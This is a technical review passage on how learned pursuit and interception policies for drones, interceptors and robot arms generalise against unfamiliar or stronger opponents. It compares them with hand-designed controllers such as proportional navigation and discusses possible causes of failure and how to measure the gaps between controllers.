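In the one-against-one chases of Gavin and colleagues, success rose as opponents became harder, contrary to what the results above might suggest. Their learned pursuers trained only against an evader that was also learning, with a separate pursuer for each arena. The table shows the share of 10,000 episodes that ended in a catch, for those pursuers and for two hand-written rules.

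| Arena | Pursuer | Hovering evader (%) | Potential-field evader (%) | Learned evader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Pure pursuit | 100.0 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Large | Fast-response navigation | 97.5 | 68.8 | 49.2 |
| Large | Learned | 20.7 | 34.0 | 66.5 |
| Small | Pure pursuit | 96.4 | 19.5 | 58.3 |
| Small | Fast-response navigation | 97.4 | 19.6 | 37.7 |
| Small | Learned | 90.7 | 71.8 | 78.8 |

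In the large arena, the learned pursuer did best against the evader it had trained with and worst against one that hovered in place. It failed in a different way against each unfamiliar evader. Against the hovering evader, it flew safely until the ten-second limit without making a catch in 74.0 percent of episodes and crashed alone in only 1.6 percent. Against the potential-field evader, it ran out of time in 8.1 percent of episodes and crashed alone in 42.3 percent.

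Gavin and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, since the evader in training was always trying to escape. The results from the small arena fit this explanation. The learned pursuer caught the hovering evader there in 90.7 percent of episodes, more often than it caught the learned evader. The researchers think the nearby walls had more often brought the evader almost to a stop during training, so a stationary target would be closer to what the pursuer had practised on.

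In the large arena, the learned pursuer's catch rate did not fall steadily as the evaders got harder to catch, though the pattern depends on how difficulty is measured. The catch rate rises with difficulty if evaders are ranked by how poorly fast-response navigation performed against them, but peaks in the middle if they are ranked by how poorly pure pursuit performed.

Other groups have seen related weaknesses against easy targets. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained one pursuer against opponents drawn evenly from a pool. For another, they drew 70 percent of the opponents evenly and weighted the remaining 30 percent towards difficult ones. The second pursuer did better against learned evaders but was worse at catching a hovering one, although the pool included hovering evaders. The training program gave hovering, circling and figure-of-eight evaders a single difficulty score, so success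 against the moving ones could make hovering ones rarer in training. When the group scored hovering separately in three further training runs, the pursuers regained the ability to catch hovering evaders.

With legged robots, pursuers lost time against unfamiliar opponents but did not make fewer catches. *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (2023) trained separate pursuers against an evader that moved at random, one that had learned to evade, and one that followed a game-theoretic strategy, and tested every pursuer on every evader. The pursuer was about 17 percent faster than the evader. A pursuer trained against the game-theoretic evader took about as long to catch the random one as it took to catch its training opponent, even though the random evader does no planning and was an easier target.

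### Unseen manoeuvres in high-altitude interception

A policy can also perform well against new target behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) simulates encounters with fast targets that manoeuvre to avoid interception. Each test consists of 5,000 runs, and a run succeeds if the interceptor passes within 25 centimetres of the target. In training, the target used three types of manoeuvre: a sustained push to one side, a regular weave and irregular jinking.

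Gaudet then changed the starting conditions and added two new types of manoeuvre. Under the new conditions, the learned controller succeeded in 92 percent of runs with the familiar manoeuvres and 92 percent when the target's weave varied randomly in frequency, but only 70 percent when the weave switched abruptly from one extreme to the other. A conventional hand-designed controller succeeded in 73, 58 and 42 percent of runs on the same three tests. Compared with the familiar manoeuvres, the abrupt weave lowered the learned controller's success rate by 22 points and the conventional controller's by 31, which suggests that this manoeuvre was hard in itself as well as new.

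This is weaker evidence about learned pursuit than it first appears, because a hand-written rule decides where to fly. The rule, a form of proportional navigation, observes the target and commands an acceleration, which the learned controller then has to produce. A new manoeuvre by the target affects the learned controller only by changing the sequence of commands it receives. The drone policies of Gavin and Bronz observe the evader directly and choose the whole response, so unfamiliar behaviour by the evader can make them fail in more ways.

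The tests of unseen manoeuvres also did not raise the target's acceleration limit. They widened its speed range from 3,000–4,000 metres per second to 2,500–4,500. In the simulator, a target's available acceleration increases with the air pressure on its surfaces, which rises with the square of its speed. At the same altitude, the fastest new targets could therefore turn about 27 percent harder than the fastest in training, but this was a side effect of the wider speed range and applied to few targets.

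### Opponents with higher limits than in training

In a separate test, Gaudet kept the familiar manoeuvres but raised the target's reference acceleration limit from 4 g, the value used in training, to 8 g (1 g is the acceleration of gravity). The learned controller's success rate fell from 95 to 83 percent, and the hand-designed controller's fell from 70 to 52 percent. The hand-designed controller was not trained on these targets, so its 18-point drop suggests that stronger targets were harder to hit. The learned controller's smaller drop therefore need not mean that it generalised badly.

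A third controller combined the hand-designed controller with a learned policy that adjusted its settings during flight. At 4 g, adding the learned policy raised the success rate by 10 points, to 80 percent. At 8 g, outside the training range, it raised the rate by only one point, to 53 percent, although the full learned controller kept its advantage over the hand-designed one.

Other tests that raise an opponent's physical limit above its training value are hard to find, but two raise the evader's speed. In both, several pursuers try to trap a faster evader among obstacles by cutting off its escape routes.

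*AMBUSH* (2026) proposes a planning method for this task and compares it with a learned policy trained against an evader 1.6 times as fast as its pursuers. The tests covered speed ratios from 1.2 to 2.0. The learned policy succeeded in 70 percent of trials at ratios below 1.6 and 40 percent at ratios above 1.8. A decline is plausible, but there were only five trials at each setting. If the 40 percent represents two catches in five, a policy whose true success rate was still 70 percent would make two or fewer catches about one time in six. The planner's developers also re-ran the learned policy themselves, and they had less reason to get the best out of a rival method.

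Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three simulated drones against a scripted evader 1.3 times as fast as the drones, then varied the evader's speed in an obstacle layout not used in training. Their main policy, which includes a network that predicts the evader's path, kept a high capture rate against faster evaders. The capture rates of hand-designed pursuers fell as the evader's speed increased. The capture rate of a learned policy without the prediction network first fell, then rose again.

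Chen and colleagues attribute the recovery to the evader's difficulties at higher speeds. It had too little time to change direction, and the pursuers could catch it in its blind spot during turns. The evader followed a rule that kept its speed constant and set its direction by adding up repulsive forces, so moving faster did not improve its choice of when to turn. An evader with a learned policy and the same top speed might have slowed down to turn.

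The plain policy's results also varied widely between training runs. At the training speed, it caught the evader in an average of 61.7 percent of episodes over three runs, with a standard deviation of 27.5 points. The main policy caught the evader in every episode in all three runs. Three runs are too few to tell how much of the plain policy's dip and recovery would recur in new runs.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found a 100 percent success rate at every evader speed it tested, while the success of competing methods dropped at the higher speeds. The constant success rate is evidence of generalisation only at speeds that were absent from training. It could also mean that the evader was too easy to catch for its speed to matter.

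*AMBUSH* shows that tests against scripted evaders can be misleading. Its planner caught scripted evaders in every trial, even when they were twice as fast as the pursuers. When people steered the evader and could see the whole map, the planner succeeded in 40 percent of trials at a speed ratio of 1.2, 20 percent at 1.6 and none at 2.0. The planner uses neural networks to speed up its search but is not a learned policy. The same caution still applies to any pursuer tested against scripted evaders.

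The three tests that raised the opponent's limits, by Gaudet, by Chen and colleagues, and in *AMBUSH*, all used scripted opponents. They therefore don't show what happens when an opponent is physically stronger than any in training and has also learned to use its strength, which is the case that matters most to someone defending against a capable adversary. The two studies by Gavin and his co-authors don't show this either, because they used equal limits.

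### Graded opponents on real hardware

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew their main pursuer 31 times on real drones against seven kinds of evader. The pursuer and evader drones had the same capabilities.

| Evader | Captures / flights | Average flight time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 5 / 5 | 2.5 |
| Circling | 5 / 5 | 1.9 |
| Potential field | 4 / 5 | 5.7 |
| Steered by a person | 3 / 3 | 3.1 |
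| Learned, same training method | 5 / 5 | 4.3 |
| Learned, even draws from the pool | 2 / 5 | 5.8 |
| Learned, newest rivals only | 3 / 3 | 6.2 |

The pursuer caught the hovering evader, the circling evader and the learned evader from its own training method in all 15 flights. It caught the other four kinds, which were not part of its training, in 12 of 16 flights. If familiarity made no difference, all four failures would fall among those 16 flights about one time in 17. This suggests that familiarity helped, though the unfamiliar evaders may also have been harder to catch. Flights took longer against every learned evader than against the hovering and circling ones, even where the pursuer never failed, so flight times can show a difference that success counts from so few flights miss.

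The pursuer flew against each kind of evader only three to five times. A pursuer with a true success rate of 55 percent would win all five of five flights about one time in 20.

Table tennis provides a better way to grade opponents, because leagues and rankings sort players by ability independently of any robot. Neither player pursues or evades the other, but each tries to hit balls that the other cannot return. Google DeepMind's 2024 robot chose between several learned strokes, and *Diff-Muscle* (2026) describes its play as human-level, on a relatively simple arm. Sony AI's robot Ace, whose control system also uses reinforcement learning, has since reached a much higher level of play.

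In the first published evaluation of Ace, five elite and two professional players faced it under international rules, according to Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players*. Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both against the professionals in April 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that Ace won seven of 13 individual games (54 percent) against the elite players and one of seven (14 percent) against the professionals.

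That is a large drop for one step in ability, but it is based on very few games. If the step made no difference, there would still be about a one in ten chance that at most one of the robot's eight wins came against professionals. Professionals are also more agile and better at choosing shots, so the drop cannot be attributed to either.

The robot's results against professionals then improved quickly. Gizmodo reported that it won one of its two matches against professionals in December 2025. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and Torrente, 2026) reports that it beat eight of nine professionals in the spring of 2026, including the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives a slightly different count, with wins over seven ranked professionals between February and April.

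A table tennis robot lost to professionals in 2025 and beat nearly all of them a year later, but it did not do this with a single policy that generalised. According to *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (2026), the team improved its serving method after analysing each session, and the later sessions were mostly against professionals. The opponents' ability and the robot's practice increased together, so results from different dates should not be plotted on one degradation curve.

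### Gradual falls, cliffs and peaks

A degradation curve plots the success rate against one measure of difficulty while everything else stays fixed. Only the tests that varied speed or acceleration, and some that varied the timing of a manoeuvre, come close to producing one. The other tests compare a few strategies that have no natural order.

The learned policy in *AMBUSH* and Gaudet's learned controller both did worse once the opponent exceeded its training limit, with success rates falling by 30 and 12 points. Neither study has enough data to show whether success falls gradually, as it appears to, or suddenly. Gaudet tested only two acceleration limits, and the results fit a steady decline and a sudden drop somewhere between 4 g and 8 g equally well. *AMBUSH* tested more speeds but ran too few trials at each.

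The fall from 65.2 to 3.5 percent in the chases of Gavin and Bronz is large, but it is between two strategies, and no scale measures how different they are. Finding a sudden drop at a physical limit would require closely spaced tests on both sides of the limit. A calculation for a delayed pursuer shows that such drops can occur even with a perfect controller. The best possible capture rate on one pass falls from 100 to 50 percent at a particular evader acceleration.

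Averaging over starting positions can also hide abrupt drops in the success rate. Suppose that, from each starting position, the pursuer always succeeds below some threshold of evader acceleration and always fails above it. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 10 and 30 m/s², the average success rate over random starting positions falls in a straight line from 100 percent to zero across that interval. A gradual decline in the published average therefore does not show that a slightly more agile opponent would only slightly reduce the success rate from a given position.

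Gavin and colleagues' large arena shows the clearest peak in success rate at the training opponent. Not every policy peaked there, since the small-arena pursuer did best against a hovering evader, and the success rate of Chen and colleagues' plain policy rose again at speeds further from those in training.

A policy's success rate can be lowest against manoeuvres within its training range. Gaudet trained a controller against weaves that repeat every 0.5 to 3 seconds and tested it at three fixed periods. It succeeded in 88 percent of runs at 1 second, 63 percent at 0.5 seconds and 100 percent at 0.1 seconds, the only period of the three outside the training range. At the reference acceleration, a 0.1-second weave moves the target only about a centimetre to either side, and coming within 25 centimetres of the target counts as a hit.

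## Why learned policies fail against unfamiliar opponents

Learned pursuers fail in different ways. One flew safely against a hovering evader but ran out of time without catching it, while a team of others crashed in most episodes against a skilled evader. A single cause is unlikely to explain both failures. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each implies a different fix, so an experimenter can tell them apart by testing which fix works.

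### Inputs beyond the trained values

When an observation lies outside the range of values in training, a policy's action depends heavily on how its network is built. The drone policies of Gavin and colleagues are small networks of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The output of such a network is made up of linear pieces. The outermost pieces extend indefinitely, so the output eventually follows a straight line as an observation moves further in one direction.

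Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on simple mathematical functions and tested them outside the training data. The outputs became almost perfectly straight lines soon after the inputs left the data, so the networks failed to continue curves such as squares and cosines. They could continue a straight-line relationship only if the training data extended in every direction, and could get it wrong if, for example, one input had stayed constant throughout training.

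Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) give a numerical example in *Exactness at Inference*. A ReLU network that has learned x² between −3 and 3 has a slope of about 6 at x = 3, so beyond that point it computes roughly 6x − 9. The error is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which is 1 at x = 4 and 9 at x = 6. The error is therefore small just outside the training range but grows with the square of the distance from it.

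A similar rule limits the errors of policies. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning*, consider a new observation at a distance d from one in training. If the policy's slope changes smoothly between the two, its action differs from a chosen reference action by at most

δ + εd + ½Ld²,

where δ is the error at the training observation, ε is the error in the slope there, and L limits how quickly the slope error can grow. In the x² example, δ and ε are close to zero and L is 2, which gives d² again.

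Other networks extrapolate differently. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks of S-shaped units, which level off at both ends, approach a constant output. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that large image and text networks often drifted towards the best single guess they could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the networks' fixed internal constants dominated the output.

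The drone policies combine ReLU units with a final S-shaped function that keeps each command within its limits. If the straight-line pattern holds, an extreme observation would tend to push the commands towards full thrust or the fastest rotation, rather than towards a cautious default. This follows from the network's design, but neither drone study measured it.

A faster opponent does not always produce extreme observations. In the small arena, the drones reached about 7.5 m/s, so two flying head-on could have a relative speed of 15 m/s. If an evader flees at 12 m/s from a pursuer flying at 7.5 m/s, their relative speed is only 4.5 m/s. Each input to the policy is familiar on its own and only the combination is new, so a check that looked at one input at a time would miss it.

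*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It studies a fixed-wing drone that pursues other aircraft using a camera. The drone's policy receives estimates of the target's distance and motion. In simulated chases that began far from the target, some distance estimates went far beyond the values in training. The policy then behaved erratically, and a small share of the chases ended in loss of control.

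The same problem may have occurred in flight. Against a virtual moving target, the drone made four interceptions in eight attempts and missed twice. The team aborted the other two attempts when the drone steered away from the target, probably because of unreasonable estimates, they think. An earlier policy failed for a reason unrelated to the target's ability. One of its inputs was the time since the chase began, and because the program kept running between chases in flight, this number grew far beyond its training values and the policy behaved unpredictably.

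van Hamersveld and colleagues also gave their policy false distance estimates. The size of its rudder movements followed the false distance, whatever the true one was. The policy therefore acts on the estimate, but this doesn't prove that bad estimates caused the two aborted flights. A better test would replay a failed chase in simulation with the suspect input held at the edge of its training range. If the policy recovered, the extreme input would be the cause.

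Network design may matter less than training. Zhang and colleagues trained controllers that hold buses at stops under normal passenger demand, and tested them at up to 50 times that demand. They tried four designs for the network's final layers, each combined with changes that made training more stable. All four versions did better than the original program, mostly because of the training changes.

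### Anticipation without memory

The learned pursuer in the large arena rarely caught a hovering evader. Extrapolation does not readily explain this, because a hovering evader is inside the arena at zero speed and so produces no extreme values. Gavin and colleagues attribute the failure to the pursuer's training against an evader that always fled.

A pursuer's best approach depends on what its opponent will do next. A fast, direct approach works against a stationary target but can overshoot one that dodges at the last moment. Training against evaders that dodge therefore rewards a pursuer for leaving itself room to respond, a habit that could keep it from closing in on a target that never moves.

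Gavin and colleagues also point to the policy's lack of memory. The policy can tell from its current observation that the evader is stationary, but not how long it has been. Their learned evader sometimes stopped suddenly before a feint. During the stop, it can look exactly like a hovering evader, so the policy has to respond to both the same way.

A few seconds of memory could let a policy distinguish an evader that will keep hovering from one that has only paused. Suppose that 1 in 100 stationary evaders will keep hovering, and that each of the others has a 90 percent chance of moving in any half-second. At first, the odds are 99 to 1 that a stationary evader will move. After two seconds without movement, they are about 100 to 1 that it will keep hovering.

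However, a lack of memory cannot be the whole explanation, because pure pursuit has no memory either and it caught the hovering evader every time. Memory would let a policy treat hovering and feinting evaders differently, but the policy would still have to learn how to catch each. Practice matters too, since the pursuers trained by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues could again catch hovering evaders after a change in how opponents were selected for training.

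A policy that anticipates its opponent can also rely on a habit that a real opponent would not have. In the three-against-one chases of Gavin and Bronz, the pursuers learned to push the evader towards the edge of its central zone and position themselves where they could catch it as it turned back. The evader turns back there only because of a penalty in training, so an opponent trained without one could fly straight on. Gavin and Bronz describe the tactic from individual flights, so its contribution to the catch rate is unknown.

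Researchers could test whether the failure comes from missing practice or missing memory by training four pursuers, with and without memory and with and without practice against hovering evaders. If that practice fixed the failure in both kinds of pursuer, without making them worse against feints, missing memory would not be the cause. If only the pursuer with memory could handle both hovering and feinting evaders, Gavin and colleagues' explanation would have strong support.

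### Ignoring the target's speed

A policy can also fail in conditions well within its training range because it does not use information it needs. Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SWEEP-Bench* with robot arms that handle objects on a conveyor belt. The objects do not evade the robot as an opponent would, but their speed determines when and where it has to act.

The benchmark has 80 simulated tasks, each tested at 13 belt speeds from 0.10 to 0.40 metres per second. Honda and colleagues included a task only if a scripted controller with access to the object's position and velocity succeeded in at least 80 percent of episodes at each of four speeds across the range. Every task was therefore manageable on both slow and fast belts. They then trained eight large pretrained models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, on 16,000 demonstrations covering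 all the speeds. One version of each model received only the current images, and another also received images from 0.1 and 0.2 seconds earlier.

Six of the eight models did best at intermediate speeds, with or without the earlier images. In a hand-labelled sample of these models' episodes, 48 percent of those at the lowest speed failed because the robot acted before the object arrived, and 69 percent of those at the highest speed failed because it acted after the object had passed.

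A policy that learned the average timing of its demonstrations would act too early for slower objects and too late for faster ones. Suppose an object has to travel half a metre to reach the arm. At 0.25 m/s it arrives after two seconds. If the policy always acts after two seconds, the object will be 0.3 metres short of the arm at 0.10 m/s and 0.3 metres past it at 0.40 m/s.

Honda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways, including by training four models separately on slow, medium and fast belts. Each resulting policy did best at the speeds it was trained on. At 0.40 m/s, one model succeeded in 39 percent of episodes after training only on fast belts, compared with 19 percent after training on the full range, even though the fast-belt training used a third as many demonstrations.

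Earlier images let a policy work out the speed, but only three models benefited much from them:

| Model | Current images only (%) | With earlier images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DynamicVLA | 12.0 | 51.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 9.5 | 35.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | 32.1 | 41.6 |

The other five models changed by between −5.6 and +0.9 percentage points. The researchers then tried to estimate the belt speed from each network's internal signals with a linear formula. In the three models that benefited, the formula accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variation in speed at the stage that produces actions. In the others, it accounted for at most 58 percent at any stage.

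In the strongest test, Honda and colleagues supplied the missing information by retraining four models with the true belt speed as an extra input, which raised their success rates by 12 to 34 points. On a real conveyor, one model's average score rose from 31 to 80 out of 100 with the true speed, and to 66 with a speed estimated from the camera images. Touching the target without completing the task earned half marks. Because the team trained each version only once, small differences between models could be due to chance.

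The drone pursuers receive the evader's relative velocity as an input, so they are less likely to overlook its speed. But they receive no input for how hard it can accelerate or turn. A policy would have to infer this from the evader's past movements, and training against only one level of agility does not reward learning to do so. Even using speed well may not be enough. Earlier images helped DynamicVLA most when the belt moved at a constant speed, but its success rate fell by 11 points when the belt sped up during an episode, even though it had trained on accelerating belts.

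### Estimates that lag behind a turn

A pursuer with a camera has to estimate the target's motion from noisy and interrupted detections. It often uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the target's next position from an assumed pattern of motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. If the assumed motion is smooth but the target turns sharply, the estimate continues along the old path until enough new measurements correct it.

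Suppose a target accelerating left at 10 m/s² abruptly starts accelerating right at the same rate. If the filter keeps assuming the old acceleration for a time τ, its position error is aτ², where a is the acceleration. After 0.2 seconds the error is 0.4 metres, enough for a pursuer with a capture radius of 0.3 metres to miss. A real filter corrects gradually, so its error would usually be smaller. Any controller that relies on the filter, hand-written or learned, receives the same wrong estimate.

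The simulations of van Hamersveld and colleagues are consistent with this account but do not prove it. One learned and two hand-designed controllers shared a filter that assumes constant acceleration, and all three succeeded less often as the target accelerated harder. Most failures were near misses or losses of the target from view. The researchers did not measure the filter's lag, and in the one simulated chase they describe in detail, the target's acceleration appears to have been constant, as the filter assumes. A target that accelerates hard is also more difficult to keep in view, which could cause the same failures without any lag.

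In the hardest simulated stages, all three controllers did better with an idealised camera that had a 180-degree view and always detected a target within it, so poor perception caused some of the failures. But the idealised camera removed noise, missed detections and most of the limits on the view together, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the filter alone. A policy can also succeed despite a bad estimate. In one flight against a real aircraft, the policy completed the interception even though the estimated distance rose from 12 to 54 metres before falling to 4.

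Giving each controller the target's exact position and velocity, while leaving the camera's view unchanged, would test whether estimation errors cause the failures. If both learned and hand-designed controllers then recovered, those errors would be the cause. Estimation errors can't explain the failures in the simulated drone chases of Gavin and his co-authors, because the pursuers there received exact information.

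### Flying close to the body's limits

A quadrotor's rotors have to hold it up as well as change its direction. Suppose their maximum thrust is twice the drone's weight. At full thrust and a tilt of 60 degrees, the drone can just maintain its height while accelerating sideways at 17 m/s². At 75 degrees, the thrust supports only about half its weight, and a drone in level flight two metres up would hit the ground in 0.9 seconds.

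Walls leave just as little room for error, because a misjudgement that would cause a miss in open space can cause a crash near a wall. In the small arena, the zone in which the evader is meant to stay ends one metre from each side wall. A drone that can brake at 17 m/s² needs about 1.7 metres to stop from 7.5 m/s, so a pursuer that follows the evader to the edge of the zone at that speed, heading straight for the wall, can no longer stop in time.

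This explains why errors are harmful, but not why some policies make so many more of them than others. The table shows four teams of learned pursuers from the study by Gavin and Bronz. All four have the same bodies and chase the strongest evader.

| Pursuers' training | Catch (%) | Timeout (%) | Pursuer crashes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the scripted evader | 3.5 | 11.9 | 84.3 |
| Against the newest rivals | 22.5 | 45.0 | 32.1 |
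| PFSP, velocity commands | 17.7 | 77.6 | 4.5 |
| PFSP, thrust and rotation commands | 88.4 | 3.4 | 7.7 |

The last team caught the evader by far the most often and seldom crashed, so crashes are avoidable when chasing this evader. The team with velocity commands, which limit agility, crashed even less often but usually ran out of time. The same opponent can therefore cause crashes in one team and timeouts in another, depending on how each trained and what its policy controls.

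The one-against-one chases also suggest that crashes depend on more than how difficult the chase is. In the large arena, the learned pursuer crashed alone in 42.3 percent of episodes against the unfamiliar potential-field evader, while fast-response navigation crashed alone in 1.0 percent against the same evader. Against the learned evader it had trained with, the learned pursuer crashed alone in 17.2 percent of episodes. In the fixed-wing simulations, where the policy had learned to fly conservatively, targets that accelerated hard caused near misses and lost targets but not loss of control.

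Researchers could use flight records to determine how much the aircraft's physical limits contributed to a crash. For each moment before the crash, they could calculate whether any sequence of commands would still have avoided it. The decision at the last such moment made the crash unavoidable, so they could then check whether a different decision there would have kept the evader within reach.

### What experiments have shown

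The best-supported explanation is that the policies fail to use a relevant variable. When Honda and colleagues changed the training speeds and supplied the missing speed, the results changed as this explanation predicts. Their evidence comes from robot arms, however, and nobody has shown that drone pursuers fail for the same reason. Experiments have also established how ReLU networks extrapolate on simple functions. Gavin and Bronz's comparison shows that pursuers with identical bodies can crash at very different rates depending on their training.

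The other explanations are still conjectures. Gavin and colleagues did not test whether anticipation or a lack of memory caused the failures against hovering evaders, and van Hamersveld and colleagues did not confirm that extreme estimates caused their two aborted flights. Filter lag is a known effect, but no one has measured its share of the failures against accelerating targets. None of these studies tested the possible causes on the same pursuer, where several could act together.

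## Whether the gap to hand-designed controllers widens with difficulty

Papers on learned pursuit often argue that hand-written rules cope with predictable targets but fall behind as targets become more agile. If so, the gap between a learned policy and a hand-designed controller on the same test should widen as opponents get harder. A policy could then succeed much less often against a stronger opponent and still be the better choice. Some published tests support the idea that the gap widens, and others contradict it. In several, the result depends on how one measures the gap.

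### Points, odds and ratios

In *Beyond Proportional Navigation*, Capelle (2025) compared a learned policy with proportional navigation on the same 1,000 simulated episodes. A quadrotor with a camera pursues a target that stays still, flies at a constant velocity or accelerates steadily, and never reacts to its pursuer. The pursuer has ten seconds to come within 0.3 metres of the target. If it gets within two metres and then starts to move away, the episode ends as a failure.

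| Targets | Learned (%) | Proportional navigation (%) | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.0 | 65.5 | 29.5 | 2.30 | 6.9 |
| Fastest-accelerating | 85.4 | 45.5 | 39.9 | 1.95 | 3.7 |
| Fastest | 88.9 | 37.9 | 51.0 | 2.57 | 5.6 |

In percentage points, the learned policy's lead is larger against both groups of difficult targets. But a policy that already succeeds in 95 percent of episodes can gain at most five more points. Statisticians often compare odds instead, which are the number of successes for each failure, or p/(1 − p) for a success rate p. A rate of 95 percent gives odds of 19 to 1, and 65.5 percent gives 1.9 to 1.

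The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 2.94 and 0.64. The gap is 2.30, so the learned policy's odds are ten times as high. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a success rate of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises 95 percent only to 98 percent. A change of one percentage point therefore shifts the log-odds more when the success rate is near 0 or 100 percent than when it is near 50 percent.

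On this scale, the gap shrinks against the fastest-accelerating targets, where the learned policy's odds are seven times the hand-designed controller's. The gap still grows against the fastest targets, where its odds are 13 times as high. The change for the fastest-accelerating targets is small on both scales, and chance could explain it if that group contains only about a hundred episodes.

The ratios in the last column lead to a third answer, that the gap shrinks in both difficult groups. Proportional navigation fails 6.9 times as often as the learned policy overall, but only 3.7 and 5.6 times as often against those two groups.

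The gap in percentage points is the number of extra catches per hundred targets, which matters to someone choosing between the two controllers for a known mix of targets. The ratio of failure rates is how many times as many targets get past one controller as the other. Log-odds are useful for comparing tests with very different average success rates, but they don't translate as directly into targets caught or missed.

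Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that two factors can appear to interact on the probability scale but add together after a transformation such as log-odds. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* sets out when this can happen. If one controller leads in both conditions and both controllers do worse in the harder one, some rescaling that preserves the order of the scores will make the two gaps equal. No such rescaling can remove a reversal, where the other controller leads in the harder condition, so a reversal is stronger evidence of an interaction than a widening gap is.

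Capelle's difficult targets also lie mostly inside the training range. Training included speeds up to 27.5 m/s and accelerations up to 5.2 m/s². The test groups covered 21 to 28.5 m/s and 4.2 to 5.7 m/s², so only their upper ends exceeded the training limits. But such targets were uncommon in training, because the simulator drew each velocity component separately and a high speed requires several large components at once. If the draws were uniform, about 12 percent of constant-velocity targets flew faster than 21 m/s.

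Gaudet's high-altitude simulations went well beyond the training range by doubling the target's acceleration limit. Whether the gap widened depends, again, on the scale. The learned controller's lead over the hand-designed one grew from 25 to 31 percentage points but shrank from 2.10 to 1.51 in log-odds.

### A lead that depends on seeing the target

With perfect sensing, the two controllers in Capelle's study succeeded almost equally often. Proportional navigation succeeded in 99.6 percent of episodes, with four failures, and the learned policy in 99.4 percent, with six. Proportional navigation was also faster, averaging 1.53 seconds per episode compared with 2.18. The learned policy's large lead appeared only after Capelle added a realistic camera with a limited field of view, noisy distance measurements and a limited range.

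Capelle identifies the field of view as by far the most damaging of these limits for the baseline. Proportional navigation steers towards a collision even if the manoeuvre turns the camera away from the target. It kept the target in view 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for the learned policy. Fast and accelerating targets require sharper manoeuvres, which make losing sight of them more likely.

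The gap can widen just as much without any change in the targets. Capelle tested three camera settings, each with higher resolution but a lower frame rate than the last. The learned policies' success rates stayed at 95.0, 95.6 and 96.0 percent, while those of proportional navigation fell from 65.5 to 63.6 and then 44.9 percent. The gap at the lowest frame rate was 51.1 points, almost exactly what it was against the fastest targets at the standard setting. Capelle trained a separate policy for each setting, so the policies, unlike proportional navigation, had practice with their own sensors.

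The starting direction also affected the two controllers differently, and the learned policy's lead was largest from the direction where it succeeded most often. It succeeded in 96.8 percent of episodes when it started behind the target and 91.5 percent when it started in front, its worst direction. Proportional navigation succeeded in about 56 percent of episodes from either direction, so the learned policy's lead was larger from behind (40.9 points) than from in front (35.2). When the pursuer started to one side, proportional navigation reached 71.5 percent and the lead fell to 24.5 points.

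Under perfect sensing, both controllers succeeded almost every time, so the test was too easy to reveal much difference between them. Agility alone might still separate them in a harder test. But the range of targets was the same in the realistic test, so the 29.5-point lead there came from the limits on sensing.

### Changing one condition at a time

In Capelle's groups, targets may differ in more than speed or acceleration. Van Hamersveld and colleagues varied one condition at a time in their simulations of a fixed-wing drone, keeping everything else at a moderate level of difficulty from the training programme. They ran 144 episodes at each setting. Their hand-designed controllers used pure pursuit and proportional navigation.

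The training programme had ten stages of increasing difficulty, but the policy never reached the success rate needed to leave the ninth, so training ended there. By then, the target could reach 9 m/s and accelerate at 0.8 m/s² along each horizontal axis. Including the smaller vertical components, its maximum total speed was about 12.8 m/s and its maximum total acceleration about 1.15 m/s². The paper's discussion gives a higher speed limit of 12 m/s along each axis, or about 17 m/s in total. These limits determine which of the later tests were outside the training range.

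| Test condition | Relation to training | Learned (%) | Pure pursuit (%) | Proportional navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceleration | Far outside | 78 | 62 | 54% |
| Steady speed of 20 m/s | Outside | 70.2 | 91.8 | Above learned |
| Approach at 45 degrees | Rare | 47.2 | 29.2 | Slightly above learned |
| Head-on approach | Rare | 57.6 | 34.0 | Close to learned |

The acceleration test gives the clearest support for a widening gap. At the highest setting, apparently 4.6 m/s², or four times the maximum in training, the learned policy still outperformed both rules. Its lead over proportional navigation was 24 percentage points at that setting, compared with at most 19 under standard conditions, where proportional navigation succeeded in 81 percent of episodes. The lead also widened in log-odds, unless the policy's success rate under standard conditions was above about 93 percent.

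Increasing target speed had the opposite effect. Pure pursuit's success rate rose as the targets became faster and overtook the learned policy's at 20 m/s. These targets flew straight, and pure pursuit usually ends up following its target from behind. When the target is almost as fast as the pursuer, the pursuer closes in slowly and has time to correct its aim. The learned policy ran out of time more often than either rule. Faster targets were harder for the policy but easier for pure pursuit, so speed does not measure difficulty equally well for every controller.

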